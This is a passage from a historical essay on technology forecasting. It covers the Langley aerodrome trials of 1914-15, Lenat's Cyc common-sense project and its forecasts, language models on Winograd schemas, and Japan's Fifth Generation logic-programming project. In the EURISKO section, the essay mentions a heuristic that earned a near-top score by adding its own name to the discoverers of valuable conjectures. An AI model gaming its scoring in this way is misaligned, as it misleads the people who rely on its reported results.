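Critics of the flight example have proposed nuclear fusion as a counterexample. A forecaster who reasoned like Kokotajlo's might have treated temperature as the key variable, used the Sun as the benchmark, and expected fusion power stations a few years after experimenters matched the Sun's temperature. Experimenters passed the temperature of the Sun's core decades ago but are still working to keep the hot gas, or plasma, stable and confined. If flight had developed the same way, engines would have matched birds in the 1890s, but pilots would still have been crashing in the 1940s.

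The comparison isn't quite fair to him, because the Sun is a poor model for a power station. Its core gives off very little heat for its volume and makes up for this with its enormous size. A practical reactor needs a high enough combination of temperature, density and how long the plasma holds its heat, so matching the Sun's temperature would not have been enough. Stronger magnets can also make confinement somewhat easier, which is another case of more power making up for less refined control.

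Fusion is therefore strong evidence against using parity with nature as a forecasting method, and weaker evidence against the idea that progress in a measurable quantity sets the date. It also gives reason to doubt that control usually comes quickly. How long a plasma holds its heat depends partly on controlling it, so nobody could meet the physical requirements first and treat control as a detail to settle later. Flight is a single case in which control took a few years, and observers could not have predicted that from the engines of the 1890s.

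### What happened when Curtiss rebuilt Langley's machine?

In March 1914 Charles Walcott, Langley's successor at the Smithsonian, contracted with the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss to try to fly Langley's machine, which had crashed into the Potomac in 1903. Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled that Curtiss was infringing the Wrights' patent. According to *Politically Incorrect*, Engler's history of the affair, Curtiss's lawyer hoped to weaken the patent by showing that an earlier machine could have flown.

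Curtiss took the machine to Hammondsport, New York, and changed much of it. Abbot (1942), in *The 1914 Tests of the Langley "Aerodrome"*, printed Orville Wright's 35-point comparison of the old and new versions and accepted its facts on the Smithsonian's behalf. Curtiss's workmen made the wings less deeply curved, replaced most of the hollow ribs with solid ones, and braced each pair of wings with four lower posts instead of one. They fitted a new carburettor and ignition and reshaped the propellers after early Wright blades. The pilot could now raise and lower the nose with the tail and use a rudder to help level the wings. Albert Zahm, the Smithsonian's representative at the trials and an expert witness for Curtiss, swore that the arrangement for sideways balance was identical in principle to the Wrights'.

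Fitted with floats for taking off from a lake, Langley's machine weighed 1,170 pounds, up from 850 in 1903. On 28 May and 2 June 1914 it left the water several times, for about five seconds at most. Walcott and Zahm declared that the machine could have flown in 1903, and the Smithsonian repeated the claim for years. Abbot withdrew it in 1942.

The later trials are more informative. The Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, whose website is devoted to the brothers and is not a neutral source, reports that Manly's old engine gave only about 35 horsepower in 1914, two-thirds of its earlier power. Curtiss's crew then fitted an 80-horsepower engine and a modern propeller. From September 1914 the machine began to fly properly, eventually covering up to 20 miles at a time. In March 1915 the crew put the old engine back and replaced the floats with skates, which cut the weight to 995 pounds. The best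 flight they measured on the frozen lake was 75 feet.

This is about as close as anyone came to changing only the engine, and it turned hops into flights. But by then the aircraft also had stronger wings and used the Wrights' principle of control, and the pilots had years of practice. The trials therefore show what extra power does once an aircraft can be controlled, but they can't show that power would have been enough without control.

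The 1914 and 1915 tests don't settle whether Langley's original could have flown either. The company says the machine needed between 35 and 80 horsepower, and that the 52 available in 1903 may or may not have been enough. Langley's defenders have a better case on power than this suggests. With the old engine, each horsepower had to carry about 33 pounds in 1914 and 28 in 1915, but only 16 in 1903. The propellers also produced 450 pounds of thrust in 1903, compared with 300 in the later tests. With 450 pounds of thrust, an 850-pound machine needed a lift-to-drag ratio of just under 2 to stay up.

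The structure was probably a worse problem than the power. In June 1915 Zahm had workers replace the added bracing at the rear with a single post like Langley's, and the rear wings folded up on the next attempted take-off. In 2004 Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and concluded that the launch put more load on the wings than they could bear. The company concluded that the 1903 machine was very likely incapable of flight. Some of the structural weakness may have come from saving weight, and a designer with power to spare could have used heavier ribs, as Curtiss did.

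### Who, when, and what was lacking in 1900

Kokotajlo and his critics agree that the Wrights flew first because of insight and experiment, not a better engine. Culick thinks someone else would certainly have invented the aeroplane if the Wrights had not.

Engine power set the earliest plausible date for flight. Even the Wrights' wings and propellers would not have been enough with the steam engines of 1886. By 1894 Chanute was discussing motors of 10 to 15 pounds per horsepower, a range that includes the Wrights' 1903 engine. An inventor who knew in 1894 what the Wrights knew in 1903 could probably have flown within a year or two. How much later flight would have come without the Wrights is harder to say, because several of the inventors who followed them had heard about their work. Kokotajlo's claim that insight didn't decide the decade therefore holds only if an error of about ten years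 is acceptable, and it doesn't explain why flight didn't come in the 1890s.

The engine was the bottleneck to flight in 1886 but not in 1900, and Chanute had noticed the change by 1894. In 1900 inventors lacked a way to control a machine in the air, reliable lift figures and a theory of propellers. A better engine could have helped with the last two much more than with control.

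## Was hand-built common sense what artificial intelligence lacked in 1984?

Douglas Lenat, the American computer scientist who started the Cyc project in 1984, thought AI programs lacked common sense, such as knowing that people have to be awake to eat and can't be in two places at once. He couldn't measure common sense the way engineers who thought the motor was holding back flight could weigh motors. But he did say how he meant to supply it, roughly how much would be enough, and when it should begin to bring benefits.

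### Programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat reached his diagnosis partly through two programs he wrote. The first was AM (Automated Mathematician), which he wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis. According to Liu's *Cyc*, a long 2025 obituary of the project, AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly looser version might be more interesting. AM always did the highest-scoring task on its list and added what it found to its concepts. It arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it drifted into trivial arithmetic, and the heuristics Lenat added helped only for a while.

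Lenat concluded that AM had used up its heuristics, so he built a second program, EURISKO, that could also invent and revise them. In 1981 it helped him win a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying small missiles. Typical opponents had about 20 large ships. The organizers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982. But Lenat went through EURISKO's output every morning and removed the bad heuristics, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. One heuristic earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Eventually EURISKO stopped producing new ideas too.

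Lenat thought people avoid getting stuck in this way because they can draw analogies from their vast everyday knowledge. His programs AM and Eurisko are weak evidence for that. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna argued that his published account of AM was too vague and inconsistent to show which part of the program produced its results. Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language it was written in. A small change to a mathematical function in Lisp often gives another sensible function, while a small change to a heuristic usually gives nonsense. This would explain, without any reference to common sense, why the programs got stuck.

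Expert systems were better evidence. These programs applied a specialist's rules within a narrow field, such as medical diagnosis, and many did it well. But they were *brittle*, meaning that they tended to fail absurdly just outside the cases they were built for. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had told it about the reddish spots. In the WIRED interview *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every subfield of AI was "hitting the same brick wall".

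John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had already identified the lack of common sense in 1983, without committing himself to a remedy. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the plan for the project, quoted him as writing that hardly any expert system had the common sense that practically every human has. He added that researchers only partly understood common-sense facts and methods, and that extending this understanding was the key problem in AI.

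Lenat and colleagues agreed with McCarthy that AI lacked common sense but disagreed about what it would take to supply it. McCarthy still considered it a research problem. Lenat and colleagues assumed that AI had for years "understood enough about representation and inference" and that the remaining work, which nobody had done, was mostly a very large job of data entry.

### Priming the pump

Lenat and colleagues thought programs knew too little to learn common sense for themselves or to read about it. They attributed the failure of decades of work on learning and language to scale up to this lack of knowledge. People usually learn about a new thing by finding something similar that they already know and noting the differences, but a program that knows only a couple of hundred things has little to compare a new one with.

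Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, a report on the first decade, made the same argument about language, with this pair of sentences:

- The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence.
- The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence.

A reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. A program can't learn this by reading, because it can't read properly until it has that knowledge. Lenat saw only one way out, which was to "prime the pump" by writing a million axioms (statements the system takes as given) by hand. From the mid-1990s, Cyc would be able to use that knowledge to gather the rest through reading and machine learning.

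The money came from MCC, a consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The 1985 plan was to choose about 400 articles, as varied as possible, from a one-volume encyclopedia. The team would encode each article's contents, then everything its writer had assumed the reader already knew. After that, 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the other 30,000 or so articles, each by copying and editing the most similar one already in the system. To enter Britannia metal, for example, they would start from pewter.

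The first article the team tried was three sentences about coke, the fuel. They found that it relied on a good deal of knowledge that no encyclopedia would print. If you split a piece of coke, each half is still coke. A process often leaves its residue where its raw materials were. Factories make coke from coal, and metal from ore and coke, because the products are worth more than what goes in. The team was surprised by how often the missing knowledge was about economics and human motives.

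In autumn 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles this would level off at about one for every ten articles. The plan depended on something like this decline. A team can enter most of common sense if the stock is large but finite. If every new subject brings as many new assumptions as the last, copying and editing won't help much.

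### One inference, and why exceptions multiply

The plan gives another example, which came from McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader sees at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and that he had heard the news, though neither sentence mentions it. For a program to work this out, someone has to write rules such as these, which simplify the ones in the plan:

$$\text{ReactsTo}(p,e)\rightarrow\text{AwareOf}(p,e)$$

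$$\text{AwareOf}(p,e)\rightarrow\text{AliveAfter}(p,e)\wedge\big(\text{Witnessed}(p,e)\vee\text{HeardOf}(p,e)\big)$$

Here $p$ is any person and $e$ any event, the arrow means "implies", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". The second sentence about Wellington supplies the starting fact that he reacted to Napoleon's death. The first rule implies that he was aware of the death, and the second implies that he was still alive after it and either saw it happen or heard about it. He therefore outlived Napoleon.

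To decide whether Wellington saw Napoleon die or heard about it, the program also needs the facts that Wellington was somewhere else at the time and that nobody can be in two places at once. It needs still more facts to explain why the news would reach him. Newspapers and gossip spread word of famous people's deaths, old enemies take an interest in each other, and people like to be the first to tell an important man something. We wouldn't expect Wellington to have heard if Napoleon's barber had died on St Helena that day.

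These rules also have exceptions, as almost every common-sense rule does. For instance, people can grieve over a death they know is coming, and may die before the person they are grieving for. One of Cyc's assertions was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. That is wrong in an operating theatre or in total darkness.

Cyc's builders dealt with this by treating most assertions as true by default, so that a more specific fact could override them, and by placing each assertion in one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. The rule about noses belongs to a context that assumes adequate light, so it doesn't contradict the statement that nobody can see anything in the dark. To use the rule in another context, the system has to bring along any assumptions the second context doesn't share.

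At first the team also gave every assertion a number for how certain it was. But dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and the team found this unmanageable. They replaced most of the numbers with statements that one assertion is less likely than another, and had the system weigh arguments for and against a conclusion.

By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of contexts, including weddings, camping trips and supermarkets. Liu reports that by 2010 it had more than 20,000, some of them 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and cites a study in which a trained specialist could need several minutes to find the right context for a new fact. The team also had to replace its original representation language with a much more expressive logic. The original language described each concept as a form with slots to fill in, which made it awkward to state that Austin is between Dallas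 and San Antonio, or that one country believes another wanted something.

The new logic made reasoning slower, and Lenat accepted that the system would miss some conclusions that follow from its stored knowledge. Programmers eventually added more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules. Liu reports that by 2007 the most general module was so slow that the whole system ran faster with it switched off.

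These were sensible repairs, and the 1985 plan had allowed for redesigning the language. But they are evidence against the assumption that AI researchers already understood enough about representation and inference, and McCarthy was closer to the truth on this point.

### The forecasts and the outcome

Lenat gave dates often enough for us to compare them with what happened. The 1991 and 2001 forecasts in this table come from press interviews that Liu collected, so journalists may have made them more definite.

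| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Encode a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles in roughly a decade | The team turned from the articles to the unwritten knowledge behind them |
| 1991 | 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which Cyc learns more readily by reading than from people | About 1 million hand-written axioms in 1995 |
| 1995 | Very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years | In 2006 a system that gathered facts automatically, with Cyc checking them, produced correct sentences about half the time |
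| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as a typical person knows | About 15 million by 2015 |

Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu pieced these figures together from decades of scattered statements. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the work, gives a compatible but vaguer number, "tens of millions" of rules, in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021).

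Liu is a harsh critic whose summary overstates the claims in Lenat's papers in two places. Liu reads the 1985 plan as promising the entire encyclopedia for 150 person-years. That estimate covered only the data enterers, who would each do about one paragraph a day, and not the researchers' own, much slower work. Comparing it directly with 2,000 person-years therefore exaggerates the overrun. Liu also says Lenat predicted in 1995 that Cyc would start learning on its own within ten years. Lenat wrote only that the project was moving towards the point where it could support learning, and that he had high hopes. In the same article, though, he recalled that the plan had been for learning to begin in the mid-1990s, so it was already due.

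The amount of human work per assertion is more revealing than the missed dates, because it should have fallen steeply if the early assertions had primed the pump. The first million assertions took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 assertions per person-year. The full 30 million averaged 15,000 per person-year. Liu finds a bigger improvement later, with the cost per assertion falling from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015, but suspects that by then staff were mostly formalizing rules their customers had already written down.

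I wouldn't put much weight on either calculation if we had only the counts. Lenat himself called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Cyc could represent a thousand professions with a thousand rules plus one saying that professions rarely overlap, instead of needing a million more rules like "surgeons are rarely masons". As late as 2023, Lenat still described people checking each new axiom by hand before it went in, which is a simpler sign that Cyc never began to learn on its own.

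### What outsiders saw

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in 1994 with a list of questions for the system. *CYC: Building HAL*, a page on a University of New Mexico website, says he found it impressive as an experiment but somewhat unstable, and not ready for anything outside a narrow range of tasks. *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a later mailing-list post, says he hardly got started on his list. It estimates that Cyc had since tripled in size, to 1.4 million assertions, but expresses doubt that this would have made a qualitative difference to what Pratt saw.

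Both accounts are second-hand, and a single visit to an unfinished system proves little, but nobody published a better test afterwards. Davis and Marcus, who are sympathetic to systems that reason with explicit symbols, noted in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that no systematic evaluation of Cyc had been published. Liu also found no results on any public benchmark, and got no reply after asking Cycorp for some. Cyc may have been better than the lack of published results suggests. Still, Lenat spent decades telling audiences that pronoun puzzles like the one about the demonstrators would expose the weaknesses of rival systems, and publishing a good score on a few hundred of them would have been an easy way to promote Cyc.

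Cyc did find customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* mentions the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic. At the clinic, doctors looking for study participants could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation on the sac around the heart). MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) explains that the system was meant to return the right patients, along with the chain of reasoning that led to each. Lenat told MIT Technology Review that he was now seeking commercial uses partly because of "the doneness of Cyc".

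He later said that the clinic's project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries were already there. If that's accurate, it is the best evidence that a broad store of knowledge saves work in a new field. It is weaker evidence about understanding language, because the doctors wrote in a restricted style and then picked the intended meaning from options on the screen. Liu thinks ordinary database and expert-system methods could have done the same job. Former employees posting anonymously online suspected that this was also true for some of Cyc's customers, but nobody seems to have compared Cyc with those methods.

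Cyc also influenced other work. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on the project in its early years and later at Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context, have touched most people's lives. Cycorp stayed in business for decades while most expert-system companies disappeared, and neither its survival nor Cyc's influence depended on the pump working.

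### What supplied common sense instead?

At the end of his 1995 article, Lenat asked, "Is CYC necessary?" and answered, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically." He had also said fairly precisely what would settle it. He wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve sentences like the pair about the demonstrators, while a few facts about the world make them trivial.

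*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, proposed a test made of paired sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy, but with "small" instead of "big" it refers to the suitcase. The test built on a sentence Terry Winograd had introduced in the early 1970s, about city councilmen refusing demonstrators a permit. The designers wanted the answers to be obvious to people, and they tried to avoid items that a program could solve by word association. A sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it was going so fast" would be a bad item, because "fast" is associated with racing cars.

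At the first Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, the best program got 58% right on a test where guessing would score close to half. Progress after that came from language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. These models assign a probability to any sentence, so researchers could replace the pronoun with each noun it might refer to and compare the probabilities of the resulting sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that by 2019 several models given extra training on similar problems had passed 90%.

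A program could get common sense from text even though people rarely write it down, because unwritten knowledge influences what they do write. Lenat spoke of having to encode this knowledge, the white space in documents, instead of the print. Nobody bothers to state that a saddened man is alive, but in millions of stories the characters who grieve go on to do other things and the dead ones mostly don't. A model is better at predicting what comes next in a text if it picks up this pattern.

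Memorization doesn't seem to explain much of the test score, although the items had been online for years. Brown and colleagues, who presented the language model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), flagged 45% of the items as possibly overlapping with its training text, but the model did only slightly worse on the rest.

A more serious worry was that models might be relying on shortcuts. Sakaguchi and colleagues wrote about 44,000 new problems for *WinoGrande* (2019) and removed those that a program could solve from superficial cues. The best models scored between 59% and 79%, depending on how much training they got, while people scored 94%. In 2020 Lenat cited this gap as a sign that such models still fell short. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 87.5%.

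So the evidence went against Lenat on his own example. He had argued that a program needs knowledge to learn to read and must read to get knowledge, so people have to supply the initial knowledge by hand. But this holds only if the program must finish acquiring one before it starts on the other. A language model starts with neither and gains a little of both with each round of training.

Douglas Lenat was much less wrong about the learning programs of 1984 than about learning in general. Those programs did stop making progress, and nobody then had the computers or the digital text to train anything like GPT-3. But he mistook this for a permanent limit on learning, and for almost forty years he repeated the argument in much the same words against one kind of learning system after another.

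Models that learn from text also tend to be weakest where there is little text. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday physical knowledge in more than 100 languages, with many questions about local food and customs. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in some less widely written languages. Random guessing would get half the questions right. Hand-written rules could in principle fill these gaps, but collecting more text would probably be quicker.

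### The case for the defence

Lenat died in 2023. In his last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), he and Gary Marcus listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its answers, reasoning deductively, and weighing arguments for and against a claim. They argued that language models produce plausible but not necessarily correct text, and that nobody can trace how a model reached an answer. Cyc can show every step of its reasoning, so somebody can find and change a faulty rule. They proposed combining the two, with Cyc checking what the model writes and the model helping to translate ordinary language into Cyc's formal language.

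I find the argument about tracing convincing as far as it goes. A hospital that has to justify a decision can trace it through an explicit chain of rules in a way it can't with a fluent paragraph. But the proposal reverses the original plan. In 1985 hand-written knowledge was supposed to make reading possible, and in 2023 Lenat wanted a language model to do the reading for Cyc. According to Liu, Lenat and Marcus granted that the chatbots of the day were often better at reading than Cyc. This makes hand-built knowledge a possible complement to language models. That is a reasonable claim, but it differs from the 1985 claim that machines needed such knowledge in order to read.

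Others still think something like Cyc is missing. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees wholeheartedly that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. Chaudhri and colleagues, in *A Community-Driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), report on a workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed a possible successor to Cyc. They maintain that AI still lacks a general store of knowledge that anyone can use and verify, citing gaps in language models' knowledge and robots that can't plan because they lack knowledge about the world. They suggest an open framework to which many groups would contribute modules, tied to practical applications. That would avoid Cyc's isolation, but it is unclear whether contributors could agree on shared meanings, given that 20,000 contexts caused trouble inside one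 company.

Cyc grew larger than Lenat had said beforehand would be enough. His figure was a million axioms by one account and 10 million facts by another, and Cyc ended up with about 30 million. The project didn't run out of money either. This weakens another possible defense of Cyc, that it never got a fair trial because it was never big enough. The threshold could be 300 million, but a defender would then need to explain why the work per assertion had fallen so little by the time Cyc reached 30 million.

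I think the diagnosis of brittleness identified a real gap but proposed the wrong remedy. McCarthy had described the gap before Cyc existed and without mentioning Lenat's remedy, so this judgment doesn't depend on redefining the gap in hindsight. Programs in 1984 did lack common sense, and those that later acquired a good deal of it are much less brittle. The further claim that machines could not learn language until people had written this knowledge down for them was wrong, because the hand-built part turned out not to be needed.

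## Did logic programming join knowledge processing to parallel computers in Japan's Fifth Generation project?

The consortium that paid for Cyc formed in response to a Japanese project based on a different diagnosis of what was missing. MITI, the Japanese ministry for trade and industry, launched this Fifth Generation project in 1982 and, with private companies, set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the research. In *The direction the FGCS Project will take*, the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi (1983), described logic programming as the "missing link" that would unify the fields of computer science. He also thought logic was the key to designing parallel computers, in which many processors work at the same time.

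A committee planned the project from 1979 to 1981, in well over a hundred meetings. Koichi Furukawa, who led the design group for the project's main language, later wrote an overview of the committee's proposals. Kahaner (1993) passed it on to American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The committee wanted computers that would draw inferences from stored knowledge and run on many processors, with a logic programming language as the interface between hardware and software. It also set a measurable target of a prototype with a thousand processors that would make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

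In *Metalogic machines*, Ringwood reconstructs the reasoning behind this plan, with what he admits is a great deal of hindsight. A conventional computer had one processor, which fetched everything from memory through one channel. Programs that reason over stored knowledge look things up constantly and in no regular order, so people blamed this channel for slowing them down. A machine with many processors could avoid this bottleneck, but someone had to find a way to program it.

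ICOT chose to start with a programming language and work up to the applications and down to the hardware. Engineers who start from the hardware often build clever devices that don't help. Ringwood cites a team that designed a machine for the language Smalltalk. Each of their ideas made some operation much faster, but none significantly improved overall performance. Starting from the applications risks producing a machine that is good for only one task, such as recognizing speech. Ringwood doesn't claim that the arguments for picking Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, were compelling, and he compares the choice to faith.

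There were positive reasons too. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, a paper from the project's early years, Robert Kowalski thought logic programming could make a major contribution to AI, databases and software specification, and had more potential than other approaches for exploiting parallel machines. National prestige was another reason. According to *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), a critical account, MITI wanted to show that Japan could do more than copy American computers, and researchers outside the United States had done most of the work on Prolog-style languages.

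Kazunori Ueda, who designed the core of the project's main language, has since described the plan more cautiously than Fuchi did. In his slides for a talk, *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages", 2018), Ueda draws knowledge processing and parallel hardware as two boxes with a "big gap" between them, and puts logic programming in the gap. In a journal article, *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018), he calls this role for logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis". The claim that logic programming could connect knowledge processing to parallel hardware is separate from the claim, suggested by Fuchi's phrase, that this connection was what computing lacked.

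### A logic program in three lines

This Prolog program describes a small family:

```
parent(bob, cal).
parent(ann, bob).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are the facts that Bob is a parent of Cal and that Ann is a parent of Bob. The third line is a rule. Its capital letters stand for people still to be identified, `:-` means "if", and the comma between the conditions means "and". So X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and that Y is a parent of Z.

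To find who is a grandparent of whom, Prolog matches the question with the left side of the rule, which leaves two conditions to prove, `parent(X, Y)` and `parent(Y, Z)`. It checks the first condition against the facts in order. The fact about Bob and Cal matches if X is Bob and Y is Cal. The second condition then requires a fact that makes Cal somebody's parent, and there isn't one. Prolog therefore undoes its last choice and tries the next fact, which is called *backtracking*. The next fact makes X Ann and Y Bob. Bob is a parent of Cal, so the answer is that Ann is Cal's grandparent.

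The programmer stated what a grandparent is, and Prolog found one without instructions for the search. The same three lines will also find all of Cal's grandparents, or check whether Bob is one. This made logic programming attractive for knowledge processing, because an expert could in principle state what she knew and leave the computer to work out how to use it.

The search also seems easy to divide. One processor can try the fact about Bob and Cal while another tries the fact about Ann and Bob. The first fails, the second finds the answer, and neither has to wait for the other. Researchers call this OR-parallelism, since either fact might work. In AND-parallelism, one processor works on `parent(X, Y)` while another works on `parent(Y, Z)`. This is harder because both conditions have to hold for the same Y. If the first processor picks Cal for Y and the second picks Bob, they have to detect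 the mismatch, and one of them has to start again.

### Why the parallel language gave up automatic search

ICOT started with Prolog but soon ran into what Furukawa called "one serious problem", Prolog's lack of concurrency. The language could not describe several activities that run at the same time and send each other messages. In April 1983 Furukawa's group began designing a replacement, Kernel Language 1 (KL1). They wanted a general-purpose language that could express parallel algorithms and that they could use to write the machine's whole operating system.

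An operating system can't use backtracking to undo its effects on the outside world. If it prints a page and then finds that it chose the wrong rule, the page stays printed. Ueda (1989), in *Parallelism in Logic Programming*, argued more generally that a program can explore many possible proofs but can interact with the outside world in only one of them. He thought this was a more fundamental obstacle than the technical difficulty of coordinating backtracking across processors.

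ICOT invited three researchers already working on the problem: Keith Clark and Steve Gregory from Britain and Ehud Shapiro from Israel. Shapiro said the draft requirements for KL1 had "too many good features". After that, by Ueda's account, the group looked for the smallest set of constructs that would turn logic programming into an expressive concurrent language. In December 1984 Ueda came up with Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), and wrote a working prototype in a day and a half. The hardware designers liked its simplicity, and early in 1985 ICOT adopted it as the basis of KL1.

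A rule in GHC has an extra part called a guard:

```
goal :- guard | body
```

The guard is a condition for using the rule. Processors may check the guards of several rules at once, but as soon as one holds, the program commits to that rule and discards the others for good. A goal that lacks the information to check a guard waits until another goal supplies it. Two goals can therefore pass messages through a variable they share.

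For many jobs, committing to one rule loses nothing. Ueda's example is a stack, a store where you take out the newest item first. It has one rule for messages that add an item, one for messages that remove an item, and one for the end of the messages. Only one rule fits any given message, so the discarded rules would have been useless. If the messages add 5, then add 6, then remove two items, the program returns 6 and then 5, regardless of the order in which the processors do the separate pieces of work.

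The family tree is different because nothing in the question shows which fact to use. A direct translation into GHC may commit to the fact about Bob and Cal, find that Cal has no children, and fail, even though the fact about Ann would have worked. Ueda acknowledged that languages of this kind are *incomplete* as theorem provers, meaning they can miss answers that follow logically from the program.

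*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, places this "language shift" at the point where the project combined parallelism with logic programming. The planners had expected logic programming to connect knowledge processing to parallel computers, but the logic language that could control a parallel machine had lost the automatic search that made logic languages attractive for handling knowledge.

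Programmers could still search in KL1, but they had to write the search themselves, for instance by having the program keep a list of untried alternatives. Ueda devised a way to translate one class of search programs automatically. ICOT also wrote a theorem prover in KL1. The American researcher Mark Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, noticed that a matching routine written in KL1 was slowing down one version of the prover. Prolog has this general kind of matching built in.

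The choice split the field. Some researchers argued that the new languages were not logic languages at all, and wanted to run ordinary logic programs in parallel instead. Ueda's side replied that ordinary logic programs weren't expressive enough to describe efficient parallel algorithms. He proposed using concurrent logic languages to build efficient systems that deal with the outside world, and ordinary ones to describe problems at a high level. But the project had started from the idea that one kind of language could do both. Ueda's 2018 slides show logic programming filling the gap alone at first, then concurrent and ordinary logic programming filling it as two separate fields by 1993. In the late 1990s, he conceded in *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming* that many people saw little connection between the two.

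*Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* goes further and reports that ICOT had trouble with concurrency itself. Its example is a shared resource that any number of readers may use at once but a writer must use alone. The trouble can't have been crippling, though, since ICOT's programmers wrote an operating system of about 200,000 lines entirely in KL1.

### The machines and their targets

Ueda's slides give these figures for the main machines:

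| Machine | Date | Processors | Inferences per second | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | December 1983 | 1 | 35,000 | 100 |
| PSI-II | December 1986 | 1 | 330,000 | 300 |
| Multi-PSI | March 1988 | 64 | 5 million | 6 |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million | not given |

An inference is roughly one successful match of a goal with a rule or fact. The grandparent question takes four inferences, so even PSI-I could have answered it nearly 9,000 times a second. The single-processor machines ran Prolog-like programs and the others ran KL1, so speeds aren't strictly comparable between the two pairs.

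The speed ICOT reached in 1992 is less certain than the table suggests. The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues put it at 150 million inferences per second, and Stickel put it at 100 million. But Furukawa's forecast for later machines implies only about 200,000 for each processor of the 1992 generation, or around 50 million for 256 processors. The higher figures may be peak speeds on favourable programs. If we accept them, ICOT reached the low end of its target range, using machines with at most 512 processors instead of a thousand. Furukawa expected a large cabinet of processors to reach a billion by about 2000.

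The project's cost is less uncertain. Furukawa puts government spending at about ¥8 billion in the first three years, ¥22 billion in the next four, ¥21 billion from 1989 to 1991 and ¥3.6 billion in 1992. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives a total of ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and a staff of around 100 young engineers. Ueda gives a range of 40 to 100 researchers, presumably because the institute grew. A recent popular account by Tokyo Weekender gives a figure of ¥57 billion, but this covers the period to 1994, so it probably includes the ¥2.8 billion follow-on project.

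### What a $5,000 workstation could do

In June 1992 several foreign researchers wrote evaluations of the project. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, told ICOT that its PSI machines surely had no market, because the latest Prolog compilers gave comparable performance on $5,000 workstations. Workstations also ran all the other software that buyers depended on. Machines built specially for Lisp had already failed for the same reason.

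Stickel explained that a specialized processor can beat a general-purpose one of the same generation, but its makers have to recover their development costs from far fewer buyers. The makers of a mass-market chip can spend their larger revenue on improving it, until it does well even at tasks that don't suit it. Furukawa reported that the sequential speed of one of ICOT's processors quadrupled every three years. If ordinary processors improved at the same rate, a special design that was four times faster would lose its advantage by arriving three years late. The German logician Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, also noted this timing problem, though he still believed special hardware ought to help a logic language.

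None of this settles the matter for the parallel machines. Clark asked ICOT to compare them with a standard multiprocessor running KL1, and Stickel pointed out that large standard multiprocessors weren't really on the market yet. He thought that in 1992 no better machine existed for ICOT's work. So the special hardware may have been a reasonable testbed, even if it was a poor product.

The follow-on project provided a better test, and KL1 evidently didn't need its own processors for long. The project's programmers wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 into the common language C so that programs could run on ordinary computers. Ueda revived KLIC in 2016 and reports that one core of a current machine ran it ten times faster than ten cores had twenty years earlier.

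### Failure, success, or an invented goal?

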